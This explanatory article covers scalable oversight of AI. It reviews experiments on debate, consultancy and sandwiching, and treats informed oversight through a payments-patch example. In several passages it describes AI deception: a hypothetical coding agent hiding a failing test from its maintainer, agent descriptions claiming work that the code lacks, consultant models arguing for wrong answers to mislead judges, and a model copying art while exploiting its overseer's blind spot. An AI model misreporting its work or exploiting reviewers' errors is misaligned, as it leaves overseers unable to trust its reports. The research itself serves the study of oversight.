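# Which Side Holds the Missing Context in AI Oversight

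## What does it mean for one side to be missing context?

AI oversight means checking an AI system's work before relying on it or training on it. The reviewer, a person or another model, decides whether an answer, a plan or a piece of code is good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people score or compare a model's answers, and the training pushes the model toward whatever scored well. If reviewers reward a bad answer, the model learns to give more like it.

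*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can do some tasks and demonstrate them to the machine. They can judge but not perform others, such as making an oddly controlled robot do a backflip. They cannot even judge the results of a third group, because the behavior is too hard to follow or the flaw too subtle to notice. Supervising a model on this third group is the problem of *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs.

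In software, the problem is partly the volume of code. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, meaning models that read, edit and run code on their own. One said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but are now ten or twenty thousand, and that people have started to give up reading them. The methods meant to help also succeed less often as the overseen system gets stronger, as every method did in an earlier study of four oversight games cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

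### Four ways to help a reviewer

In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, who picks the winner. Irving and colleagues conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one of their examples, the question is how many primes lie below some enormous number. One debater states a total and how many of those primes fall in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debaters then split that half in the same way, and continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

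In *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer, with no opponent, and the judge may question it. It is the usual comparison for debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of feedback training, in which the reviewer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

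In *critique*, a model lists faults in an output and the reviewer decides what to make of them. In *recursive evaluation*, the reviewer judges parts of a large piece of work, or judges other evaluations of it. Bowman and colleagues describe a family of such methods, including recursive reward modeling, for which they cite *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In that method, roughly, people train a model with help from a second model that points out things worth considering, and they train the second model in the same way.

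### Missing context and missing skill

Researchers designed all of these for a reviewer who is at a disadvantage to the model. The reviewer may be missing context, meaning information about the particular case, or there may be a *capability gap*, a difference in skill that remains when both sides look at the same material. Giving the reviewer a contract they have not seen supplies missing context, but it helps little if they cannot follow contract law.

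Kenton and colleagues studied differences in both information and ability. On some tasks, only the debating models could read an article containing the answer. On others, everyone saw the same question and differed only in ability. They used GPQA, a set of very hard questions, both with a hidden article that explains the answer and with no article. They regard the hidden article as an artificial handicap and would rather see debate tested on real differences in ability. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They gave the debaters no privileged material and chose a debater that beat the judging models on standard benchmarks.

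A debate has to handle a capability gap and missing context differently. The prime-counting game works on a capability gap because it reduces a question the judge cannot answer to one the judge can. When context is missing, there may be no answerable question to reduce it to. Irving and colleagues allow debaters to show the judge small pieces of material that is too big to read in full, provided the debaters cannot falsify what they show. They give the example of a coin flip, where debating whether the coin landed heads or tails is useless if the coin is never shown.

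Documents can also fail to help the model. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave two coding agents tasks from three software projects, with and without the files that record each project's conventions for agents. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs with no file and 55.6 percent with the full file, while Codex passed 58.8 percent and 56.9 percent. Khatri then read the near misses. In one, the task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In Khatri's reading, the agent had the facts but chose the wrong design. The study covers only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculates that it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

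### One patch, four situations

A maintainer, the person responsible for a piece of software, asks a coding agent to speed up a function that calculates payment fees. The agent sends back a patch with a short description.

Suppose the agent ran the tests, saw one fail on refunds, and left that out of the description, so the maintainer sees no sign of the failure. The failing test is *model-held context*, meaning that the model has it and the reviewer lacks it. Code review today usually works much like this. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Needs in Code Review* that a reviewer usually gets the changed lines and the agent's own account of them, but not the record of what the agent read, ran and abandoned. The account can be wrong, and in an analysis they cite of 23,247 agent-written submissions, the most common inconsistency was a description claiming work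 that the code did not contain. The whole record is often too long to read during a review, so Estes and colleagues propose short extracts, each tied to the step it came from, but they have not yet tried these on reviewers. They also note that when the record shows a passing test, the reviewer still needs skill to judge whether the test exercised the change.

In cases of *reviewer-held context*, the reviewer has relevant information that the agent lacks. Suppose a partner company checks the fees against its own books, and its software relies on the function rounding each fee to the cent before adding them up. No document mentions this. The agent changes the function to add first and round once because that is quicker. On three one-dollar charges at 2.6 percent, the old code rounds each fee to three cents, for a total of nine, while the new code adds them to get 7.8 cents and rounds to eight.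 Every test passes. Only the maintainer reviewing the patch, who remembers the week the partner's books would not balance, has the information that shows it is wrong.

Once both sides have the failing test and the rounding rule, neither is missing context, but the patch can still be bad. For example, it might store recent results to save time, and under heavy traffic two requests might sometimes overwrite each other. The maintainer has everything needed to spot that bug on screen, so whether they spot it depends on their capability.

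In other cases, neither the agent nor the maintainer has the fact that matters. For example, the partner may have replaced its software last week and now rounds differently. The agent and the maintainer can't discover this by arguing, however honestly they do it. A good critic might notice that nobody had checked, but someone would still have to call the partner.

In real patches, both sides can be missing context. The agent may know about a failing test that the maintainer hasn't seen, while the maintainer knows a rounding rule that the agent doesn't. It is then unclear who should make the final decision. Researchers have modeled this question as a game with private information.

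### Why tacit context stays out of the prompt

The rounding rule is *tacit context*, meaning context that the reviewer holds, that nobody has written down, and that the reviewer may find hard to state. The maintainer may therefore have found it hard to include the rule in the request, even though it would take only one line to write down.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, a person can recognize a familiar face without being able to say how. Software researchers use the term more loosely. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) includes whatever people do not share with a project because they struggle to put it into words or do not realize they have it. The rounding rule is knowledge the maintainer does not realize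 they have. They could state it in a sentence if they thought of it, but a request to make a function faster would not bring it to mind, though seeing the patch might. A senior engineer's sense of where a change belongs is closer to Polanyi's example of recognizing a face. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees called it taste and wondered how anyone could define or measure it.

It would help if the agent asked for the context it lacks, but *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that it may not know there is anything to ask about. The agent in the study solved 19.1 percent of a set of tasks from specialized codebases. Giving it the source code of everything the correct solution depended on raised its success rate to roughly 23 percent. Summaries of the domain knowledge, which the agent wrote after exploring the code, added little.

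In one failed task, the agent had to assemble a document-search component. Its code ran without error but passed none of the tests. The project wrapped every search query in a fixed template before encoding it, so the documents needed the same template, but no file documented this requirement. The component also had to register its language model in a shared directory, or later stages would silently fall back on a different model. The agent never looked for either convention, and its reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed it was missing information.

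Lyu and colleagues heard the same complaint from practitioners. A developer who wonders why some code looks odd asks whoever wrote it, but one practitioner said the model "has no way to ask." Some teams now set their agents to stop and consult a person when the agents lack knowledge they need, and 83.5 percent of the practitioners surveyed rated this effective. However, it can only work for gaps that the agent detects, and Jiang and colleagues' agent did not detect either of its two gaps.

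Some of this knowledge can be recovered from conventions that the code already follows. Jiang and colleagues blanked out existing functions, had the agent rewrite them, compared the results with the originals, and stored a lesson wherever the two behaved differently. With those lessons, the agent beat the best competing method by a relative 16.7 percent. This approach would add little in the payments example, because the agent can already see in the old function that each fee gets rounded, but the function doesn't show that anyone depends on the rounding. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) makes the general point that contextual information an AI tool cannot reach cannot affect its results.

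Missing tacit context and missing skill are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Khatri attributed the login-token mistake to poor design judgment, but someone who had worked on that project for years might say that everybody there knows to renew tokens early.

### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, named the worry about context that only the model holds the *informed oversight* problem. He wants the overseer to be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. In one of his examples, a model earns approval for making original art. The overseer sees a fine painting but cannot tell that the model copied it, because the evidence lies in how the model made it. The overseer can check which pictures the model looked up along the way, but there may be no record of pictures it memorized in training.

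Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent A that produces an action y and an overseer B that gives it a reward B(y). B cares about U(y), the action's true value. The reward works as intended if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict the estimate's errors. Then, as far as A can tell, pursuing the reward is the same as pursuing the true value. But if A has copied a painting and B does not know it, A can predict the error, and the reward gives A an incentive to exploit it. This can happen even if B is smarter than A, since A may have had a thought that B did not.

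Christiano's condition covers both kinds of gap. An overseer who observes everything the agent observes still fails the condition if they don't understand what the agent understood from it. However, the condition covers only context that the overseer lacks. A maintainer who has seen the failing test and remembers the rounding rule may fully meet it, but the agent will still write the wrong patch because the condition doesn't require anyone to tell the agent the rule.

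### Sandwiching

Oversight methods are hard to test because if nobody can judge the model's work, nobody can tell whether the method succeeded. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this that she called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result.

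Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used an answer key instead of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialized exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. The model had the full story, but participants had only five minutes, which was not enough time to read it.

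| | Person alone | Best result from model alone | Person with model | Experts (published estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
| Timed story questions | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% |

On the exam questions, participants lacked general knowledge, while on the stories, the time limit left them without context that more reading time would have supplied. For the stories, they asked the model for quotations and checked them against the text. For the exam questions, they had no text to search, so they cleared the conversation and asked the model again to see whether its answers stayed consistent. When their pooled answers reached the highest confidence level, 99 percent, they were right 88 percent of the time on the stories and 81 percent on the exams. Each task had only four participants, after Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person who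 did too well unaided, and participants saw the correct answer after every question, which no real overseer does.

In a sandwiching experiment, the reviewer under test is always the one who lacks something, and outside experts or an answer key provide the correct answer. A commenter on Cotra's post described a case in which both sides lack something. A business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what the deal should do but no legal training, while the lawyer has the training but doesn't know what the owner wants. The expert here would be an owner who is also a lawyer, and the commenter expected that person to write a much better contract than the pair could. With the rounding rule, there is no such third party to consult at the end, because the maintainer under test is also the only person who knows the answer.

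## Does debate help when only the models have the evidence?

In most early experiments on debate, the debaters could read a document that the judge could not see. The documents were stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Researchers take a question about a story and keep two of its four answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. Two debaters read the whole story, and each defends one answer. They may quote short passages, and software marks a quotation as genuine if it matches the story. The judge sees the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters write, then picks an answer.

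The story is context that only the models have. Most of the stories are little-known science fiction, so the judge can rarely answer from general knowledge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, calls the judge "blind" and describes the hope that such a judge could do as well as someone who has read the story.

In the first two studies the judges could still look at the story for a short time, and debate did not help them.

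### Two early null results

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers through a freelancing site. Each writer argued for one of the two answers in at most 500 characters and supported it with one to three snippets from the story. Writers earned 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended and 10 cents when the chosen answer was correct, because the wrong side is harder to argue.

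The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the complete story. Some saw only the story, some also saw snippets for both answers, and some saw the story, the snippets, and the arguments. For about half the questions, the wrong answer had passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. On those, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with snippets, and 71.7 percent with snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked the same way on the remaining questions, so the snippets helped judges but adding the arguments did not. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

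The earlier arguments may have failed to help judges because each writer had argued without answering the other side. To test this, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had ten writers rebut the existing arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). They tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. With only the story and snippets, these judges chose correctly 74.8 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 72.8 percent when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2 percent when the counter-arguments were added. The drop was too small to be statistically reliable. Judges could also abstain, and they did so more often when the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, but the arguments still made no difference.

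### Debates between people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge had no direct access to the story. People stood in for capable future models as the debaters. Nineteen participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

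The scoring rule encouraged judges to be honest and quick. A judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50–50 scores −1, while one who continues twice and ends with 90 percent on the correct answer scores about −0.25.

Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. A consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so judges could read the same amount per round in both formats. Consultancies also took longer, averaging four rounds compared with 2.7 for debates. The average consultancy score was −1.24, so judges would have scored better on average by declaring 50–50 at the outset.

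A weakness of the comparison is that Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the pool of participants changed in between. The difference between debate and consultancy was barely statistically significant, both before and after they adjusted for who was judging.

The same study also tested GPT-4 as the debater, again with human judges, and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges even without an opponent, which left less for an opponent to correct. Judges reached the right answer 87 percent of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong one, and only 74 percent of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived judges 40 percent of the time.

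### What an opponent can quote

One question appeared in both human formats, with opposite results. In the story *The Cool War*, a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cuban agents. The question was whether he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans or wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The first answer is correct, but the second has a good quotation to support it, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side welcomes any disturbance near the United States.

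After one round of debate, the judge leaned 70–30 toward the wrong answer. In the third round, the debater defending the scapegoat answer quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has stolen from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. The judge ended the debate 99 percent sure of the correct answer.

In the consultancy, a single consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven turns. When the judge asked what evidence someone on the other side would use, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested but never that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge asked for the opening and closing lines of the story, which didn't help, and chose the wrong answer with 60 percent confidence. The judge remarked that evidence might be hidden but had no way of knowing what to ask for.

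In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, judges' failure to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant contributed to 52 percent of the wrong verdicts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites this finding and notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. The maintainer reading a coding agent's description of its own patch is also in that position. If the agent leaves out the failing refund test, a second agent could quote the failure from the test log, provided it has the same log and the maintainer can confirm that the quotation is real.

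Having an opponent is not enough, however. When GPT-4 debated the Pashkov question against itself, both sides kept quoting the line about disturbances. After four rounds, both had also quoted a report that the invoice was in the stolen car, but neither had quoted the passage where Pashkov put it there, and the judge was still at 50–50.

### Debates between models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got language models to do better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 candidate arguments at each turn, and a second model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per argument for debaters and 300 for consultants. The judges were either models or people, and in the human test 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

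They also tested judges who saw only the question and the two answers, and model judges who had the full story. Comparing the two conditions shows how much the missing context helps.

| Debaters and judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people debate, people judge | – | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debates, people judge | – | 80% | 78% | same estimate |
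| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo debates and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo debates, people judge | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

For the model judge, the full story was worth 44.5 percentage points. Khan and colleagues express a method's success as a share of that distance:

(accuracy with the method − accuracy with question only) ÷ (accuracy with full story − accuracy with question only)

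By the table's figures, debate recovers about 63 percent of what the judge lost by not reading the story, and consultancy recovers about 13 percent.

This calculation is only rough for the human figures, because the 60 percent came from a separate batch of 24 questions, and the 89 percent came from the people who originally checked the QuALITY test, on questions chosen somewhat less strictly. Debate recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy if 89 percent is the true ceiling, but only about 70 percent of it if careful readers would have scored 100 percent.

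Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, because the debaters' skill grew faster on the correct side than on the wrong one. With consultants, judges became less accurate as the models grew more persuasive.

### What checking a quotation achieves

The software in Khan and colleagues' experiment checks only whether each quotation exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels each quotation verified or unverified, and the judge is instructed to trust only the verified ones. Model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations anyway.

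To test how much the quotations mattered, Khan and colleagues ran debates with arguments but no quotations. Accuracy fell because the side defending the wrong answer could lie more easily and, they write, could make up a different story in which its answer was correct. They also ran debates with quotations but no arguments. Accuracy was higher than with both, so the debaters' arguments were making the judge worse. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment because prose is more natural for people to read and closer to how people use these models.

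A match proves that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says or that the next page doesn't reverse them. Pashkov's remark about disturbances near the United States would pass the check every time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that a procedure can verify the right claim and still leave a person with an interpretation the model chose for them.

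### Training models to win debates

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments without changing the model. For debate to replace ordinary feedback in training, the model has to learn from winning and losing. Anthropic (2023) had planned this kind of training on hidden QuALITY passages, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the attempt produced no significant gain in judges' accuracy.

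Arnesen and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, by having it debate copies of itself. At each of its turns, the model being trained wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played each one through to the end of the debate and took the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer as the speech's reward, *r*. Training then pushed the model toward the better speech, and pushed harder when the difference was larger. The target probability of preferring speech *a* to speech *b* was

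σ(γ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ was 7 for debate. If the judge ends up 80 percent confident after one speech and 60 percent after the other, the model learns to prefer the first with a probability of about 80 percent. No step requires anyone to know the correct answer.

After training, the model won 67 percent of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31 percent. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo adjusted to give realistic probabilities, became 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar gain. Training also led the debater to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself.

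Arnesen and colleagues then took debate apart to see where its advantage over consultancy came from:

- With one consultant arguing for one answer, the judge was right 68 percent of the time.
- With a separate consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged, accuracy was 72 percent.
- With both consultants' speeches side by side, but neither responding to the other, it was 75 percent.
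- With a real debate, it was 77 percent.

Seven of the nine points therefore came from hearing both sides, without any rebuttal. One-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, also did as well as two-turn debates. These results fit poorly with the original theory, in which debate works because an opponent can expose a lie, but they may only mean that an eight-billion-parameter model was poor at rebuttal.

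### Why did the first studies find nothing?

Michael and colleagues list three main differences between their experiment and the two that failed. Their judges couldn't read the story, could let the debate go on as long as they wanted, and could ask questions. Later results make the first difference the most convincing explanation for the different outcomes.

Questions from the judge seem to matter least, since human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were equally accurate with and without them. The evidence on debate length is more mixed. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, but in Michael and colleagues' debates between people, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues also argue that the possibility of another turn keeps debaters honest in open-ended debates, but experiments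 with a fixed number of rounds can't test this.

Access to the text made a clearer difference. Parrish and colleagues' judges had 90 seconds to skim or search the story, and they got about two thirds of the questions right without any help. Khan and colleagues' judges saw only the question and got 48 to 60 percent right. The studies chose their questions differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a judge who can look something up has less need of a debater to point it out.

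The studies also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations from both sides. The later studies tested whether two opposed advocates are better than one, which is a much easier test to pass. Khan and colleagues also ran something close to the earlier comparison, removing the arguments and leaving the quotations, and they too found that the judge did better without the arguments. The positive and negative results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

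### When no quotation settles the question

Human judges got the answer wrong in 12 percent of debates and 22 percent of consultancies, and Khan and colleagues read every one of these cases. In two thirds of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater never used it. To the judge, this looks the same as deliberate concealment. Michael and colleagues found the same fault in 46 percent of failed debates between people, even though many of the debaters were experienced. Better debaters should make this mistake less often, though a better opponent would also exploit it more quickly.

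Greater skill may not help with some other failures. In 26 percent of Khan and colleagues' failed debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14 percent it depended on large inferences beyond the text. A debate could fail for several reasons. For example, a reader may know why a character acted from the tone of thirty pages, without having a single sentence to quote as proof.

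Claims about what a document leaves out are also hard to support. In one of the questions that Parrish and colleagues used, the wrong answer said that an alien ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The writer on the other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no quotation can show. A blind judge can only notice that the opponent, who has every reason to quote a passage that mentions them, hasn't done so. That is decent evidence if the opponent has searched well, but a judge in consultancy doesn't have it because there is no opponent.

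Short stories are an easy case because debaters can argue from a small part of the text. In the debates between people, they revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average. Michael and colleagues doubt that this would work for knowledge built up from many examples, such as an expert's intuition or a feel for a language, because a debater might be unable to state it briefly or say where it came from. Some of a model's knowledge could be like this too. Khan and colleagues raise a similar problem with facts that a model absorbed in training and can't trace to a source. They also note that their models had been trained toward honesty, so the results may not carry over to models that try to deceive.

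### Finding the evidence or judging it?

Later researchers have built on these experiments but consider them narrow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* raises the main objection, that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the passage. This suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better verification. Carro and colleagues also note that hidden text and verified quotations limit how far an experiment can test the theory's predictions.

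Much of the evidence already described supports the objection. Parrish and colleagues' judges benefited from snippets but not from arguments. Judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. When training made debaters more useful, the debaters also quoted more. Judges in these experiments may be doing little more than reading the right paragraph after someone else finds it.

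But a judge is less likely to see the right paragraph when the person choosing the quotes would prefer to keep it hidden. Human consultants quoted more than debaters did, revealing 5.8 percent of the story by the end compared with the debaters' 3.5 percent, yet their judges were less accurate. The judge of the Pashkov consultancy saw pages of genuine text, none of it relevant. Debate added a second reader with a motive to look for the passage that the first had left out. That may be most of the help a reviewer needs when the only problem is missing context, as with a maintainer who hasn't seen a test log. It would help much less if the reviewer had the log on screen and couldn't follow it.

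Khan and colleagues ran into this difference before they settled on hidden stories. They first had GPT-4 debate before a judge that was another copy of GPT-4 with the same information, and debate did worse than asking the model directly on nine of ten sets of questions. Using GPT-4 to debate before a weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't help either. The team suspected that when no text was hidden from the judge, it could ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, and that the weaker judge couldn't weigh the arguments well. Dan Valentine, a co-author, later wrote on the AI Alignment Forum that these failures weren't strong evidence, since the team had spent only a few weeks on them and hadn't trained the debaters. He wanted to see the test repeated with GPT-5 debating before a GPT-4 judge, with nothing hidden from either.

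## What remains of debate's benefit when both sides see the same material?

If debate helps only by giving the judge evidence it lacks, the benefit should disappear once the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, using the same formats on tasks with and without an article hidden from the judge.

They turned nine existing tests into two-choice questions and sampled 128 questions from each. In three of the tests, only the debaters had a source text: the QuALITY stories, a set of Wikipedia pages, and the expert explanations for GPQA's science questions. In five others, the debaters and the judge saw only the question. These covered exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, questions designed to tempt models into common falsehoods, and GPQA without the explanations. The ninth test used questions with images that everyone could see.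 Gemini Pro 1.5 played every debater, over three rounds. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models.

Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. That is an easy comparison to win, since the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A harder comparison is with the judge answering alone, without the article or any help:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden from judge | Debate compared with answering alone, same text for everyone |
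|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no reliable difference (p = 0.1) |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | no better | worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, there was again no reliable difference between formats (p = 0.11). If the format made no difference, there would be an 11% chance of seeing a difference at least this large. When there was an article, giving it to the judge worked better than any other method, even for the weakest judge.

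Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges, which were weaker than the debaters but not hopelessly weak, and conclude that debate's benefit on shared material is small or absent. The Gemini Pro 1.5 row is better evidence about the effect of hiding the article, because the same model argued and judged, so there was no difference in skill in either column. Debate helped when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see and hurt when both had the same material.

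Even so, the type of task changes along with the information gap, so this comparison can't isolate the gap's effect. Most of the hidden-article questions test reading, while those where both sides see the same material include arithmetic and logic. GPQA appears in both groups, but in the hidden-article version, the article gives the debaters a solution. A better test would keep the questions and articles fixed and run each debate before two judges, one with the article and one without. Kenton and colleagues let judges answer directly under both conditions, but ran debates only with the article hidden.

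### Evidence the judge had and didn't use

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 shared-text debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Half were logic exercises, and the judge made a logical error in 11 of those 12. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't act on it. The other 12 came from the questions about common falsehoods. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and only one debate depended on a fact that the judge would have needed an outside source to check.

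When debates failed in Khan and colleagues' study, the honest debater had usually picked poor quotations, but when these logic debates failed, it had often said the right thing. Better debaters can't do much to prevent the second kind of failure, which may be why stronger debaters raised accuracy on the hidden-article tasks but made little difference on the shared-text ones.

An opponent helps judges catch wrong answers, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't show. A model in ordinary use gives the answer it prefers, so Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen. Without an opponent, judges were about as easily convinced when that choice was wrong as when it was right. The consultant's choice was correct for 84 percent of the shared-text questions, so a judge who always agreed would score 84 percent on them without catching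 a single mistake. With an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. On shared-text questions, adding an opponent left the strongest judge's overall accuracy about the same and lowered that of the weaker judges.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants answers might as well trust the consultant, but for training, it matters more that the judge catches mistakes.

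### People as judges

Carro and colleagues found a clearer benefit for human judges. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one, the judge had to decide whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

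The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its advantage in final scores was smaller, at about nine points. When models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be chance (p = 0.068).

Even when no article was hidden from them, the human judges mostly lacked the facts about supersonic aircraft that the debaters had learned in training. Telling a judge that a supersonic airliner once carried paying passengers is more like showing them a passage than walking them through a proof. The two model judges could already answer most of the questions, so they had less to gain from being given such facts.

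### Letting the debaters concede

In a standard debate, neither side may switch answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *PRAXIS*) allows it. Two strong models that have given different answers to an expert-level question exchange arguments for up to five turns. At each turn they identify the crux, the particular step they disagree about, and then either keep their answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer. All three models see the same question.

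The test used 620 questions on which exactly one of the two strong models had been right at first. Average accuracy was:

- 19.6 percent for the weak judge alone
- 49.2 percent after a debate
- 57.0 percent after reading separate arguments from the two models, with no exchange between them
- 62.1 percent after disagreement resolution

Choosing at random between the two models' answers would score 50 percent. Debate therefore narrowed these judges' options to two answers but gave them no visible help in choosing between them. Always accepting the better model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6 percent, more than any of the methods. Favoring the better model doesn't fully explain how disagreement resolution performed, since that method still beat debate in 11 of 12 settings when Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time.

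The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed almost nothing to this success. The two models agreed at least 96 percent of the time, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. If both settled on the wrong answer, the judge approved it. The method also assumes that the models are honestly trying to find the truth, which an overseer would want to check. The study therefore supports Kenton and colleagues' doubts about debate before a weak judge, but it is mostly evidence about how well strong models correct each other. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

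### A critic that is free to agree

The best results for debate with nothing hidden come from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which neither side has to defend an assigned answer. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it thinks the solution is correct and why. After two rounds of further speeches, a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of colored grids.

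The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because a judge that approves everything can look accurate when most solutions are right. They first calculate a score called F1 for each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2 × (solutions rightly given the label) ÷ (solutions given the label + solutions that deserved it)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60.8 percent of solutions are correct and the judge approves every solution, its accuracy is 60.8 percent. Its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

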